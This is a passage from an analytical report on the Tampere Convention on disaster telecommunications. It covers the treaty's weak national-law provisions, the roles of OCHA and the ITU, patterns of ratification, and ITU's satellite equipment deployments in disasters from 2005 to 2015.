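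Some governments wanted foreign teams to buy radios locally. In the IFRC study, Hugh Peterken, the federation's head of information systems, explained that this works badly because the same manufacturer sells different models in different regions, and technicians arrive without the training or tools to configure the local ones.

Export controls can also hold up equipment before it leaves its home country. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, participating states restrict exports of some communications equipment and software that could have military uses. These controls have kept charities and national Red Cross societies from using their preferred equipment, although governments have made exceptions for particular disasters. Article 9 lists export restrictions as a barrier but preserves obligations on export controls, so it offers little help.

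Zimmermann wrote that governments and relief agencies were already following the Convention's principles as standard guidelines, even in countries that had not joined. The survey, carried out about three years later, makes that hard to believe as a general claim. But the survey is now about twenty years old, so it can't show how often customs officers hold up satellite terminals today.

### From the treaty to the customs desk

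According to an ITU training page, customs and telecommunications officials can't ease the import or use of emergency equipment unless national law instructs and authorises them to. This is slightly overstated, since some constitutions make treaties part of national law automatically. But even in those countries, officers would find few usable instructions in Article 9, which doesn't specify which radios to admit, for how long or who must approve them. National governments would have to write those rules, and the qualifiers in Article 9 allow them not to.

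Some European governments indicated when they joined the Convention that they could not fully implement it on their own. Ireland declared in 2005 that full implementation had to follow the European Community's procedures where the Community was responsible for parts of the Convention. *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication resources for Disaster Mitigation* records declarations on the same subject from Spain, in February 2006, and from Montenegro, which was not a member of the Community. Customs duties are the most likely example, because member states set them jointly. Ireland or Spain could speed up its own radio licensing but could not change the common customs rules alone.

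Sri Lanka wrote its duty-free scheme only after the tsunami struck. The IFRC study found that many countries improvised in this way. Few had laws ready for foreign assistance, and rules made after a disaster often caused confusion.

India is a better test of the long-term effects of membership, because it signed and ratified the Convention on 29 November 1999, well before most other parties. In 2010 the South Asian Telecommunication Regulators' Council (SATRC) set out to list which of its members had joined and to summarise the benefits they had gained. Its report, adopted in April 2012, gives the dates of India's signature and ratification but no Indian law, licence exemption or customs procedure that resulted. The entries for Sri Lanka and Pakistan list none either. For the benefits, SATRC referred readers back to its description of the treaty and added that "serious efforts are still required".

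India had been committed to the treaty for more than twelve years when SATRC wrote its report to persuade more countries to join. A working exemption for satellite phones in India, SATRC's largest member, would have been the best example to cite. Instead, the report recommended that members create a clear licensing framework for relief equipment, encourage licence exemptions and revisit their rules on imports, frequencies and type approval. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that India had changed nothing.

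## What the UN relief coordinator and the ITU are supposed to do

Relief teams could work around many of the gaps in Articles 5 and 9 if they knew each country's rules in advance and had a standard agreement ready to sign. The Convention makes the Emergency Relief Coordinator responsible for providing this help, with ITU's support. Some of it exists, mostly thanks to ITU, but several documents the coordinator was supposed to produce are hard to find.

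### The coordinator's duties

In the full text of the treaty, *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication resources for Disaster Mitigation*, the coordinator has seven main duties.

| Duty | Article | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Develop model agreements on providing telecommunication resources, and circulate them along with best practices | 3 | "Best efforts" |
| Run the information systems that the Convention needs, and inform states of its terms | 3 | "Best efforts" |
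| Pass on requests for help | 4 | "Shall", immediately |
| Help states to wind up assistance | 6 | "Shall", if they ask and need it |
| Develop a model payment agreement | 7 | "Shall", with no deadline |
| Keep and circulate lists of national authorities | 8 | "Shall", "expeditiously" |
| Circulate an up-to-date list of the measures that governments have taken to reduce regulatory barriers | 9 | "Shall", "regularly and expeditiously" |

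The coordinator is required only to use "best efforts" on the Article 3 tasks, which include producing a model agreement for lending satellite terminals. The model agreement on paying for the terminals is not an Article 3 task, so the coordinator must produce it.

Article 2 limits all of these duties to "coordination activities of an international nature". The coordinator can tell Belmark which official in Avaria handles radio licences, but can't order that official to issue one. According to the unofficial 2007 commentary on the Convention, experts added this limit during the drafting so that the coordinator would not interfere with a state's rights.

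The treaty provides no budget, staff or secretariat for this work, and it doesn't require the States Parties to meet. Many other treaties have regular conferences where members can ask what the secretariat has done and set its budget. The Tampere Convention doesn't require the coordinator to report to anyone. A government that wanted the model payment agreement could ask the coordinator for it, but couldn't use the dispute procedure in Article 11, which covers only disputes between States Parties.

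The coordinator is not a party to the treaty, but the UN Under-Secretary-General who held the post in 1998 accepted the role in a statement at ICET-98. The delegates wrote the title "Emergency Relief Coordinator" into the text, so the duties would pass to another official if the UN gave that official the title.

In practice, OCHA staff who already ran a project on emergency telecommunications did the work. *Background Paper on Working Group on Emergency Telecommunications* (2000) describes this arrangement for the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), the forum in which UN agencies and other relief organisations coordinate their work. According to the paper, OCHA had been considering since 1998 whether to replace the project with a permanent unit run jointly with ITU. OCHA expected the change to make the work considerably more effective, but it depended on finding enough money. Ten years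 later, OCHA still chaired the working group and ran its secretariat.

OCHA had little money for this kind of work, as a separate project shows. In 2007, ITU assigned OCHA an international dialling code, 888, for disaster relief. A feasibility study then found that the code would need expensive infrastructure, and members of the working group asked for a more realistic plan. In 2010, OCHA still had to "initiate a project (including necessary funding)".

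### The job that the ITU turned down

Early drafts of the Convention divided the work between an operational coordinator and a technical coordinator, and the experts who wrote them thought ITU might take the technical post. ITU did not support the idea, so the drafters dropped it. The commentary doesn't give ITU's reasons. One may have been the cost of the permanent extra work, but that is a guess.

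Under the final text, the coordinator must seek help from ITU and other UN agencies, particularly with the lists in Articles 8 and 9, but ITU has no duty to provide it. Article 2 also requires any technical support to be "consistent with the purposes of those agencies", which gives ITU a further reason to refuse.

ITU might have been a better choice for the Article 9 list. Its members are governments, and it routinely deals with their regulators, who approve equipment and issue radio licences. OCHA mainly does disaster relief, so it would have to build those contacts itself or ask ITU for them.

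ITU did agree to cooperate. In 1998, its Secretary-General and the Emergency Relief Coordinator concluded a cooperation agreement through an exchange of letters. ITU's member governments then passed a series of resolutions on the Convention:

- In Minneapolis in 1998, Resolution 36 instructed the Secretary-General to work closely with the coordinator on "practical arrangements" for implementing it.
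- In Istanbul in 2002, Resolution 34 repeated the call for close cooperation and invited the coordinator to collaborate with ITU in return.
- In 2006, a new version of Resolution 34 asked ITU's development bureau to support governments that were working to implement the Convention.
- Also in 2006, a new version of Resolution 36 invited governments to join "as a matter of priority" and to take all practical steps to apply the treaty.

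The ITU slides summarising the 2006 texts also list Resolution 136, which covers early warning and disaster management more generally. Across these resolutions, the emphasis moved from arrangements between ITU and OCHA to helping governments directly. That suited ITU because it could organise workshops and publish handbooks without becoming responsible for the coordinator's lists.

The ITU did a fair amount of this work. Its *Background Document for the Study Group Meeting on Question 22/2* (2007) describes a two-day meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, where all the Central African countries received legal advice on ratifying and implementing the Convention. The organisers invited officials from ministries of foreign affairs, justice, telecommunications and finance, including customs and immigration officers. This was sensible, because relief teams can't get radios through an airport if only the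 foreign ministry knows about the treaty.

By then, ITU had become more ambitious and was planning a global conference for December 2007, meant to "re-position the organization as the leader" in telecommunications for disaster management. About a decade earlier, it had not even wanted to be the technical coordinator of the Tampere Convention. It probably preferred a voluntary leading role because it could choose its projects.

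### Model agreements

There is no known model agreement developed under the Convention for lending equipment or paying for it. OCHA may have circulated drafts privately, but governments were supposed to use these documents in a hurry, so a template that is hard to find would be of little use.

The idea of model agreements has long outlasted any sign of the documents themselves. *Emergency Telecommunications in Humanitarian Relief Operations* (Ghaly, 2007), a set of slides by an OCHA official for a conference in Alexandria, included "model cooperation agreements" in a list of ways to help states. Fifteen years later, *Tampere Convention Ratification and Implementation* (ETC, 2022) still listed model agreements among the Convention's benefits. The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster (ETC) is a group of humanitarian organisations, led by the World Food Programme, that provides shared communications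 in emergencies.

UN officials had already shown they could produce such a template. The United Nations' *Model Agreement* (1996) is a form that the UN and a government can sign to speed up customs clearance for relief goods and the belongings of relief workers. A technical committee of the World Customs Organization approved it in April 1996, two years before governments adopted the Convention. But because it's written for the UN and a host country, Avaria and Belmark would have to rewrite it to use it between themselves. It also covers only imports, exports and transit, not what a donor may charge for airtime.

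As a simpler substitute, OCHA's 2000 paper recommended that relief agencies refer to the Convention, or to particular articles of it, whenever they signed an agreement with a host country. The paper argued that the treaty, though not yet in force, was already useful in this way, even with governments that had not signed it. Such a reference can bring the treaty's terms into another agreement, but it also brings in the exceptions for national law and leaves the two sides to work out the price.

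ITU's 2025 guide to joining the Convention includes a model instrument of accession, the document that a head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs to make a country a party. A form for requesting help under the Convention is harder to find.

The coordinator's duty to circulate best practices has fared better, again because of ITU. It published a handbook on emergency telecommunications in 2005 and a collection of national case studies in 2007. ITU's *Utilisation des TIC pour la gestion des catastrophes*, a report from 2010, then suggested 15 ways for governments to make it easier to use satellite equipment after a disaster. They include:

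- temporary licences for emergencies;
- exemptions for handsets that work in certain frequency bands;
- recognition of foreign type approvals;
- an end to rules that make a foreign operator set up a local company before it can get a short-term licence.

These suggestions are much more specific than anything in Article 9, and a regulator could turn several of them directly into rules.

### Contacts and equipment

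In December 1991, the General Assembly asked for a central register of the specialists, supplies and equipment that the UN could call on at short notice. OCHA set up its Central Register of Disaster Management Capacities in response. The register predated the Convention and seemed the natural place to keep the information that governments would supply under Article 8.

By 2007, OCHA had tried repeatedly to add telecommunications equipment to the register but had not finished. Members of the working group and other experts proposed dropping the equipment and keeping only a list of contacts. The register already included national authorities, so adding the officials responsible for the Convention might take little extra work. The commentary suggested that governments could amend the treaty to make this change.

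Amending the Convention would have been slow. Two-thirds of the States Parties would have had to approve the amendment, and thirty states would then have had to consent to the resulting protocol before it entered into force. The Convention had only 36 parties in July 2007.

The equipment inventory was probably unnecessary as well. Article 8 requires each government to name the authorities that can request, offer and accept help, and those that can identify what equipment might be available. The same office may do both. Details of the equipment are optional. The coordinator could therefore stop collecting equipment lists without breaching the treaty, and leaving the 2007 inventory unfinished was not a breach either.

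The British government had largely won this argument in 1998. It had objected to the resources that inventories and "action plans" would require from international coordinators and national governments, and wanted a simpler approach. The final text does not make inventories or action plans compulsory, but ITU still says on its website that the Convention requires states to produce both. An official who believes this may think joining involves far more paperwork than it does.

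The proposal to keep only contacts was good. A list of satellite terminals goes out of date whenever someone lends one, moves one or lets its battery fail. An official who answers the telephone can find out what is in the warehouse that day. Telephone numbers go out of date too, but they are easier to check.

OCHA seems to have built some kind of contact list. Its tasks in IASC's *Work Plan for 2010* (2010) included maintaining and updating "the central register of the Tampere Convention focal points", together with technical and regulatory contacts in different countries. The progress column is blank, which is normal for a plan for the year ahead. It is unclear how many governments had supplied names, or whether OCHA still keeps the list. Article 8 lets a government restrict who sees its details, so the coordinator could have a complete list without publishing it.

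### The missing guide to national rules

The Article 9 list could be more useful to a relief team than the contacts or the equipment inventory. Because the Convention leaves so much to national law, a team needs to know which permits Avaria waives, who signs the waiver and what conditions apply. The coordinator must share this information with charities and states outside the treaty as well as the parties.

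No such list has been found. In 2007, Ghaly wanted the Central Register to include government contacts for customs, licences and frequencies. A relief team would have learned from these whom to ask, but not what the rules were.

Related work at ITU covered only part of the subject. According to ITU's *Report on the Activities Relating to Emergency Communications and Climate Change* (2008), the 2007 world radio conference had instructed ITU's radio bureau to set up a database of frequencies available for emergencies. The database would help a team choose a channel for its radios, but not get the radios through customs.

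By 2015, the ETC was looking for the rest of the information itself. According to the minutes of its April meeting, it was asking ITU about customs and other regulations and planned to work with governments to map the rules in each country (ETC, 2015). The ETC could have started with OCHA's list under Article 9 if OCHA had kept a current one, so the plan suggests that the list either did not exist or was not good enough to use.

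The coordinator may not be mainly to blame, because a list depends on reports from governments and the coordinator has no power to demand them. Many governments may have had no measures to report. But if OCHA had published even a short list and named the countries that had not replied, relief agencies would have known where to expect trouble.

OCHA also lacked a settled way of applying the treaty in a large emergency. In 2007, more than two years after the Convention entered into force, Ghaly described the treaty's use in larger operations as "ad hoc" and wrote that OCHA needed a more consistent and predictable mechanism. In the 2010 work plan, OCHA still had to "establish related operational procedures".

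### What happened to the working group

OCHA relied on the Working Group on Emergency Telecommunications (WGET) for much of its work on the Convention. The group first met on 16 November 1994 to advise on a UN telecommunications project dating from the 1970s. A month later, the heads of the IASC agencies also made it their coordinating body for telecommunications. It normally met twice a year, with OCHA as chair and secretariat.

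After drafting the Convention, the group took on the task of promoting it. IASC's *Terms of Reference for the Working Group on Emergency Telecommunications (WGET)* (2003) lists this task first among the group's objectives. The 2000 paper had already assigned the group's secretariat to support the treaty under the coordinator's mandate.

But the group had many other tasks, and its members often cared more about them. Early in 2005, some IASC agencies had doubts about the group's work, and the World Food Programme attributed these doubts to the technical nature of the subject. In a note of support that the group's members endorsed (IASC, 2005), it praised the group's work on shared services, mobile networks and compatible radios. The note did not mention the Tampere Convention, which had entered into force only weeks before.

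The ETC then took over the group's shared emergency service, which had depended on unpredictable funding. Under IASC's *Emergency Telecommunications Cluster and Sub-Working Group on Emergency Telecommunications* (2006), the group kept responsibility for technical standards, training, legal questions and cooperation with ITU, and was also to oversee the ETC. Giving up the service should have left the group more time for the Convention.

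The minutes of two later meetings suggest otherwise. At Kuala Lumpur in March 2009, members worried about how the group was working and discussed the need to "revitalize and refocus" it, according to IASC's *WGET Meeting Minutes* (2009). They held no session on the Convention, though one session covered difficult national regulators. In it, Christian Hyde, a consultant, argued that relief organisations could often use a country's telecommunications law to their advantage instead of ignoring it or accepting what local officials told them. The minutes of his talk do not mention the treaty.

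IASC's *WGET Meeting Minutes* (2010), from a meeting in Panama, list no session on the Convention either, although the chair reported on a meeting about emergency telecommunications between the Emergency Relief Coordinator and the head of ITU. Members also discussed a new voluntary charter, under which satellite companies and other donors would provide free capacity after a disaster. The draft charter included features the Convention lacks, including a board, an executive secretariat and a general assembly. It also explicitly covered conflicts. The charter could offer more because it relied on voluntary help and did not need governments to change any rules.

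The group's members still heard an update on support for the Convention at IASC's *Emergency Telecommunications Working Group Plenary Meeting* in Dakar, and promoting it remained one of OCHA's year-round tasks in the 2010 plan.

WGET was still active in 2015, when it held its 35th meeting in Dubai during the same week as an ETC meeting. In a resolution that year, the ITU instructed the director of its radio bureau to collaborate with both bodies. No record of a later WGET meeting has been found. A notice on the web page for IASC's *Cluster Working Group on Emergency Telecom, Progress Report and Supporting Documents* (2005) reads "This subsidiary body completed its mandate end 2018", but it doesn't name the body, so it may refer to a different group.

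ITU and the relief agencies can still meet through the ETC, since ITU offered its Geneva headquarters for the ETC's annual meeting in May 2026. But the ETC's main job is to provide communications in emergencies. If WGET has closed, OCHA has lost the group it relied on to promote the Convention and help put it into practice.

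## Which states joined and which stayed out

Most governments never joined the treaty that OCHA and ITU were promoting. In August 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication resources for Disaster Mitigation*, listed 50 States Parties, about a quarter of the UN's 193 members. Another 31 states had signed without ratifying. The United Nations, as depositary, also counts 50 parties.

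ITU's figures are less reliable. *A Life-Saving Treaty*, an ITU web page about the Convention, lists only 49 parties and omits Saudi Arabia. ITU's commentary gives 33 signatures on the day the conference adopted the text, but both treaty databases list only 23 for that day, 18 June 1998. Nine of those 23 states have become parties, but fourteen have not, including Germany, Italy, Ghana and Chile.

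### The pace of joining

| Period | States that joined | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | 15 | 15 |
| 2003–2004 | 15 | 30 |
| 2005–2008 | 9 | 39 |
| 2009–2012 | 7 | 46 |
| 2013–2016 | 2 | 48 |
| 2017–August 2026 | 2 | 50 |

Thirty states joined in the first six years of ratifications, but only twenty joined in roughly the next twenty-one. Since the end of 2012, the only new parties have been Burundi (January 2013), Albania (2014), Cabo Verde (2018) and Saudi Arabia (June 2025). Burundi had signed on the first day and took more than fourteen years to ratify. The other three had never signed. No signatory has ratified in the more than thirteen years since Burundi did, and 31 have still not ratified.

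The deadline for signing seems to have prompted some states to act. Sweden, the United Kingdom, Hungary, Iceland and Costa Rica all signed in the last two weeks before the signing period ended on 21 June 2003. All but Costa Rica are now parties. Ratification has no deadline, so governments can postpone it indefinitely.

Only three states joined the Convention in 2005 and two in 2006, even though the Indian Ocean tsunami had struck in December 2004, two weeks before the Convention entered into force. Indonesia, where the tsunami killed the most people, has never joined. Pakistan acceded in January 2009, a little over three years after its own earthquake, though the dates alone don't prove a connection.

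Lithuania became the thirtieth state to join when it acceded on 9 December 2004. The threshold of thirty states for entry into force was a compromise. Some delegations had wanted to wait for half the members of the UN, which would have meant more than 90 states, and under that rule the Convention would still not be in force today.

The delegations that wanted a higher threshold were right that a treaty meant to let any country help any other is much less useful with few members. If two UN members were chosen at random, one struck by a disaster and the other with the equipment it needed, the chance that both were parties would be about one in fifteen. Donors and disasters aren't random, and several large donors are parties. But a higher threshold would not have added any members, and would only have kept the treaty from the states that wanted it.

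### Need and capacity

| Region | Parties | Signed only | Examples of states that did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, including Cyprus and Russia | 22 | 8 | Austria, Greece, Norway |
| Americas and Caribbean | 12 | 7 | Mexico, Ecuador, Jamaica |
| Africa | 7 | 11 | Mozambique, Ethiopia, Nigeria |
| Arab states of the Middle East | 4 | 0 | Iraq, Yemen |
| Rest of Asia | 4 | 4 | China, Japan, Indonesia, the Philippines |
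| Pacific | 1 | 1 | Australia, Vanuatu |

Europe has 22 of the 50 parties, though it needs foreign satellite terminals less often than most regions. No state in East or Southeast Asia is a party, despite the region's earthquakes and typhoons. Among the Pacific islands, only Tonga has joined.

The gaps in membership include potential donors as well as countries that are likely to need help. The United States, Russia and Germany could all send a great deal of equipment, but they have signed the convention without ratifying it. So have Nepal and Haiti, which are poor and prone to earthquakes. Article 4 covers requests from one State Party to another, so it would not cover a request from Haiti to the United States, because neither is a party. It also would not cover a request between Japan and Indonesia, which have not signed.

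Relief workers can easily confuse signing the treaty with ratifying it. *Information and Communication Technology (ICT)*, a guide from the Logistics Cluster, which coordinates supplies and transport in emergencies, says the treaty's requirements apply to states that are "signatory" to it, then refers in the next sentence to a country that has ratified. A team relying on the first sentence might expect treaty rights in Nepal or Haiti that it doesn't have.

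### Europe's legal complication

Governments in the European Union had a legal reason to hesitate. Only states can join the Convention, but EU members had already handed some of the relevant powers, probably including power over customs duties, to the European Community, the EU's main law-making body at the time. A member that joined alone might have promised things it no longer had the power to deliver. The European Commission, the Community's executive, therefore wanted to amend the Convention so that the Community could join too.

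In October 2000, the Irish parliament heard that a European working group was examining the idea and that Ireland would wait for the outcome before it considered ratifying. The wait was likely to be long. According to the ITU commentary, the treaty's amendment procedure could not be used until the treaty entered into force, and any earlier change would have required governments to reconvene the Tampere conference. Entry into force required thirty states to join, so a government that waited for the amendment was helping to delay the easier way of making it.

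In a speech to the UN General Assembly in October 2001, the EU called on UN members to sign and ratify the convention. Only two of the EU's fifteen members, Finland and the Netherlands, had joined by then.

Denmark avoided the problem in June 2003 by ratifying with a one-sentence declaration that, where parts of the Convention fell within the Community's responsibility, full implementation had to follow Community procedures. The United Kingdom joined sixteen days later with an almost identical declaration, and Sweden, Ireland and Luxembourg eventually did the same. The ITU commentary treats most such statements as repeating Article 10, under which the Convention does not affect a state's other international obligations.

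In a much stronger declaration in 2006, Spain said it "cannot implement" the Convention in areas where the Community is responsible unless the Community becomes a party. The Community never did. Read literally, the declaration means that Spain joined the treaty without accepting part of it, but it doesn't specify which part. If that part includes customs duties, a foreign team could rely on Spain's commitments about radio licences but not on those about import duty.

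Letting the Community join would also have raised problems. The UN's treaty lawyers, consulted for the commentary in 2006, said that nobody disputed the Community's power to negotiate for its members, but that its power to consent and vote for them was "more delicate". A treaty open to both the Community and its members often has to specify which is responsible for what.

The Community issue explains some of the delay in Europe, particularly in Ireland, which acceded only in August 2007. (Ireland made its declaration on joining, not in 2005 as the commentary says.) But the issue is a poor explanation for staying out permanently, because eleven states joined while they were EU members, and five of them (Finland, the Netherlands, Lithuania, France and Belgium) made no declaration. Germany and Italy could have joined with or without one.

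### Cost, security and low priority

The best-documented concern about cost came from Britain, which worried about inventories and action plans. The final text largely addressed this concern, and Britain joined in 2003 by definitive signature, three days before the signing period closed. Burundi, Liberia and Uganda are also parties, so poverty doesn't rule out membership. For most governments, the main burden of joining is probably the time it takes officials and legislators.

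Security is a plausible reason for staying out, but there is little evidence for it. Governments do restrict satellite equipment, and Zhao listed security among their reasons for regulating telecommunications. But no government seems to have said publicly that it stayed out because of foreign radios. Ten parties attached reservations or declarations, all about either dispute settlement or the European Community. The Convention also gives security ministries little reason to object, because the host can refuse any helper and keep its licensing laws. India and Pakistan both joined, although they have fought several wars with each other. Still, a cautious official who had read only a summary that left out the exceptions for national law might have advised against joining.

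Low priority fits the evidence better. In slides from July 2022, produced by ITU and the ETC, the United Nations listed the main challenges as it saw them. They included:

- little awareness of the treaty's benefits;
- long ratification procedures;
- no process for implementing the treaty, or for activating it in a disaster;
- poor coordination within governments;
- customs officers who had often never heard of the treaty.

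Cost and security are not on the list. ITU and the ETC may have been inclined to blame ignorance because they could address it with workshops. Ignorance also can't be the full explanation for the 31 signatories, since their foreign ministries knew enough about the convention to have it signed.

Several of the other challenges suggest a better reason for delay. They involve countries that joined but then passed no law, did not tell customs officers and set up no procedure. A minister considering accession could reasonably conclude from this that joining would change very little. Parliament would then put almost any other business ahead of ratification, even if nobody objected to the treaty.

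### The United States and existing arrangements

The United States signed on 17 November 1998 but has not ratified, and it does not seem to have published its reasons. The closest thing to an official comment comes from NSTAC, a committee of telecommunications and technology companies that advises the president on national security. An appendix to its report on international communications (NSTAC, 2007) lists the Convention as "not yet ratified" by the Senate but in force internationally. The entry doesn't explain why or indicate whether anyone was working on ratification.

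The committee found that American plans for international communications emergencies had not kept up with the globalisation of networks. It advised the president to work towards a global framework for responding to disruptions and, in the meantime, to make formal, reciprocal agreements with allies. It did not recommend ratifying the Tampere Convention, although the treaty was already in force and dealt with some of the same issues. However, the committee was mainly concerned with keeping networks running through cyberattacks and cable breaks, and the Convention does little about either.

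Another possible reason is that the United States could manage with the law it already had, and the same appendix contains some evidence for this. NSTAC cited the Communications Act of 1934, under which the president can suspend or amend the rules for radio stations after proclaiming a disaster or other national emergency. It also described a joint group on emergency telecommunications that the United States and Canada had created in 1988. One of the group's procedures was designed to speed people and equipment across the border during a disaster.

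So an American official could argue that the United States already had the power to admit foreign radios and an arrangement with the neighbour most likely to send them. Ratification would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. This is a reasonable case for delay, but it is an inference, since NSTAC did not give it as the reason.

A power to waive American rules can help at home, but it doesn't help an American team whose terminals are stuck in another country's airport. The United States would gain more from the treaty as a donor than as a recipient, although the exceptions for national law reduce that benefit too. Canada had the same joint group and still ratified in 2001.

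### Campaigns for ratification

International bodies have encouraged governments to join the convention. IFRC's *Regulation of Emergency Telecommunications*, a fact sheet with membership figures from November 2005, quotes a 2003 appeal from the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, in which governments take part. States that had not yet joined were "encouraged to consider acceding". According to the IFRC study of disaster law, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of about 140 national parliaments, also encouraged states to consider ratifying. Parliaments often have to approve a treaty before a government can join it.

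South Asia had a more detailed campaign. In April 2012, SATRC adopted its report in Kathmandu, citing recent catastrophes in the region. It urged all nine of its members to become parties and told those that had only signed to finish the process "on priority basis". India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka had already joined, and Nepal had signed in 1999. More than fourteen years after the report, Nepal still has not ratified, and none of the five members that had never signed has acceded.

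This failure is not very surprising, because SATRC is a council of telecommunications regulators, and a regulator can't make its country a party to the convention. SATRC could persuade the officials who license radios, but those officials then had to persuade a foreign ministry and perhaps a parliament.

The advice on how to join was also out of date. SATRC recommended that members "sign/ratify" and attached a 2007 ITU leaflet that explained how to obtain authority to sign, but no state had been able to sign since June 2003. ITU's January 2016 edition of the leaflet, *How to ratify the Tampere Convention*, repeated these instructions and still didn't explain accession, the only way for a state that had never signed to join. This probably kept nobody out, because a competent treaty lawyer would have spotted the problem, but it can't have made the process look simple.

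ITU tried again a few weeks later with *Ratification of the Tampere Convention* (2016), a letter to every member state that encouraged governments to consider ratifying. It passed on a call for renewed efforts towards global ratification from participants at an emergency telecommunications forum in Kuwait. The letter gave the wrong year for the treaty's entry into force, 2008 instead of 2005. When it was sent, the Convention had 48 parties, and two more states have joined in the ten years since.

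In slides from 2016, ITU reported that more countries in various regions were working on ratification. Its 2022 slides contain almost the same sentence, although only Cabo Verde had joined in between. Some governments may well have been working on ratification, but such work evidently seldom leads to a country joining.

ITU's February 2025 guide finally gave the correct rules for joining, and it closed with a section for Rwanda, which was not on the list of parties in August 2026. Saudi Arabia acceded about three months after the guide appeared, but there is no sign that the guide influenced its decision.

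### Following the treaty from outside

A government can adopt the Convention's practices without joining. Indonesia, for example, could exempt relief agencies' satellite phones from licensing, which is more than Article 9 strictly requires of many parties. Zimmermann believed that non-parties were already following the principles in 2003, but the later IFRC survey casts doubt on whether this was generally true.

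The coordinator's lists are meant for states outside the convention as well as parties, and under Article 9, as reproduced in the ITU commentary, a party may also open its fast-track procedures to "other States". This helps disaster relief, because working equipment is less likely to be turned away over which country sent it. But it weakens the case for joining, because a donor can stay outside and still use another country's fast-track clearance if that country allows it.

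A government outside the treaty can't request assistance under Article 4 or invoke the procedure for disputes, and foreign helpers on its territory can't claim even the qualified protection of Article 5. The government can also abandon its good practice at any time without breaching the Convention. A relief agency would therefore prefer a non-party's exemption to be in published law, where a customs officer can look it up, and not to depend only on the current minister's practice.

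## What happened in actual disasters

In the nearly 22 years the Convention has been in force, there is no known public record of a government formally invoking it by making a request, offer or notification expressly under it. A formal request may still exist in OCHA's correspondence or a foreign ministry's archive, since Article 4 doesn't require governments to publish one. In 2007, Ghaly called the treaty's use in large operations "ad hoc", which implies there had been some use. But in 2022 the United Nations still listed the lack of a process for activating the treaty as a problem, which suggests that governments were not activating it regularly.

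ITU's records are a likely place to find any formal request under the Convention that became public, because ITU often sends satellite equipment to governments after disasters. ITU's *Disaster Response*, a log of this work, has more than 35 entries from 2006 to early 2016, and none mentions the Convention. In at least six cases, a government or its telecommunications regulator had asked ITU for help, including in Uganda in 2007 and Dominica in 2015, both parties to the Convention.

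Those two requests may have fallen under the Convention without anyone noticing. Article 4 lets a government ask an intergovernmental organisation such as ITU for help by telephone, without naming the treaty or telling the coordinator. A complete request would also list the government's legal protections and licence waivers, and there is no sign that Uganda or Dominica did this. Still, a regulator's ordinary call to ITU is so similar to an Article 4 request that counting invocations can't show how much the treaty matters. Its benefits would be easier to see later, when the equipment reached customs and its operators needed licences.

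There is no sign that Ugandan officials were thinking of the treaty. Two years after the 2007 floods, the country's regulator and ITU held a three-day meeting in Kampala on using communications technology in disasters. According to ITU's *The National Workshop on the Use of ICT in Disaster Management* (2009), a commissioner from the regulator thanked ITU for the satellite phones it had sent. Participants recommended standard operating procedures, regular drills and a national coordination body. The report doesn't mention the Convention, although Uganda was a party to it and the meeting would have been a natural occasion to discuss it.

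South Asia's regulators knew the treaty well but don't seem to have used it either. In 2012, their council, SATRC, recommended that its members ask the coordinator for help with two model agreements, one on sharing telecommunications resources and one on payment. It wanted countries to charge each other no more than the cost of the help, or nothing if the help was reciprocal. Three of its nine members were already parties to the treaty, and they probably wouldn't have needed this advice if they had been lending each other equipment under it.

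### ITU's equipment pool

ITU keeps its own stock of satellite phones and portable broadband terminals. ITU says that it and its partners get equipment to a country within 24 to 48 hours of a disaster. It pays for airtime and for transport both ways, and trains local staff to use the equipment.

Satellite operators supply much of ITU's stock of emergency equipment under standing agreements. International Herald Tribune's *When disaster strikes, help could be just a phone call away* (2007), from ITU's newspaper supplement, reports that ITU sent 55 solar-powered terminals to Pakistan after the 2005 earthquake. Fifteen came from its own stock, bought under a long-term cost-sharing agreement with the operator Inmarsat, which contributed the other 40 free of charge. Relief workers used the terminals for nine months. The terminals also connected public call centres for families looking for missing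 relatives, and let 22 doctors at a hospital in Rawalpindi advise medical teams more than 100 kilometres away.

ITU made a similar agreement in 2006 with Thuraya, an operator based in the United Arab Emirates. Thuraya donates handheld phones and sells ITU airtime at a discount. A third operator, Iridium, was a partner by 2010. These agreements settle the supply of equipment and the price of airtime before a disaster, as the Convention's model agreements were supposed to do.

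In December 2007, ITU launched a Framework for Cooperation in Emergencies to speed up this kind of help. According to ITU's later account of its emergency work, more than 300 representatives of governments, companies and relief organisations attended the forum where it introduced the framework. After Cyclone Nargis hit Myanmar in May 2008, ITU sent 100 terminals and credited the framework for its quick response. It did not mention the Convention, which Myanmar had never joined.

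A government that gets equipment from ITU has little reason to use the Convention's procedures. It pays nothing, so it doesn't need written payment terms under Article 7. ITU's equipment should also cross borders more easily than a charity's, because international organisations already have legal privileges. IFRC noted in its 2006 sheet that these privileges include special rights to import and export the equipment they need.

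ITU also helps during conflicts, which the treaty's drafters avoided addressing. In 2013, it sent satellite phones and terminals through the UN's health and refugee agencies for relief work in areas of Mali affected by fighting. In 2014, it sent terminals to the Central African Republic during the crisis there. ITU can lend its own equipment whether or not the Convention covers civil wars.

ITU's equipment pool is small, however. In 2015 it sent 45 phones and terminals to Nepal, where about 2.8 million people needed humanitarian aid. That is enough to connect some officials and rescue teams, but not to support a large relief operation or replace the transfers between governments that the Convention was meant to make easier.

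### Ten operations compared

The table covers ten operations from 2005 to 2015 for which some information exists about what ITU sent and when. Most of the details come from ITU's log. The table lists membership at the time of each disaster.

| Disaster | Status | Who asked | What ITU sent | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, floods, 2007 | Party | Regulator asked ITU | 22 or 25 phones and terminals (accounts differ) | Weeks after the floods began |
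| Uganda, mudslides, 2010 | Party | No request recorded | 20 phones | Left Geneva two days after the mudslides began |
| Pakistan, floods, 2010 | Party | No request recorded | 100 broadband terminals | Some equipment in August; the 100 terminals announced on 2 November |
| Dominica, storm, 2015 | Party | Government asked ITU | Phones and broadband terminals | Same day, going by the date of ITU's notice |
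| Haiti, earthquake, 2010 | Signed only | No request recorded | 40 terminals at first, then 60 more with experts to run them | First batch within the month |
| Nepal, earthquake, 2015 | Signed only | Government asked for international help in general | 35 phones and 10 broadband terminals | Announced within two days |
| Pakistan, earthquake, 2005 | Neither | No request recorded | 55 terminals | "Immediately", according to ITU |
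| Indonesia, tsunami and eruption, 2010 | Neither | No request recorded | 40 broadband terminals | About a week |
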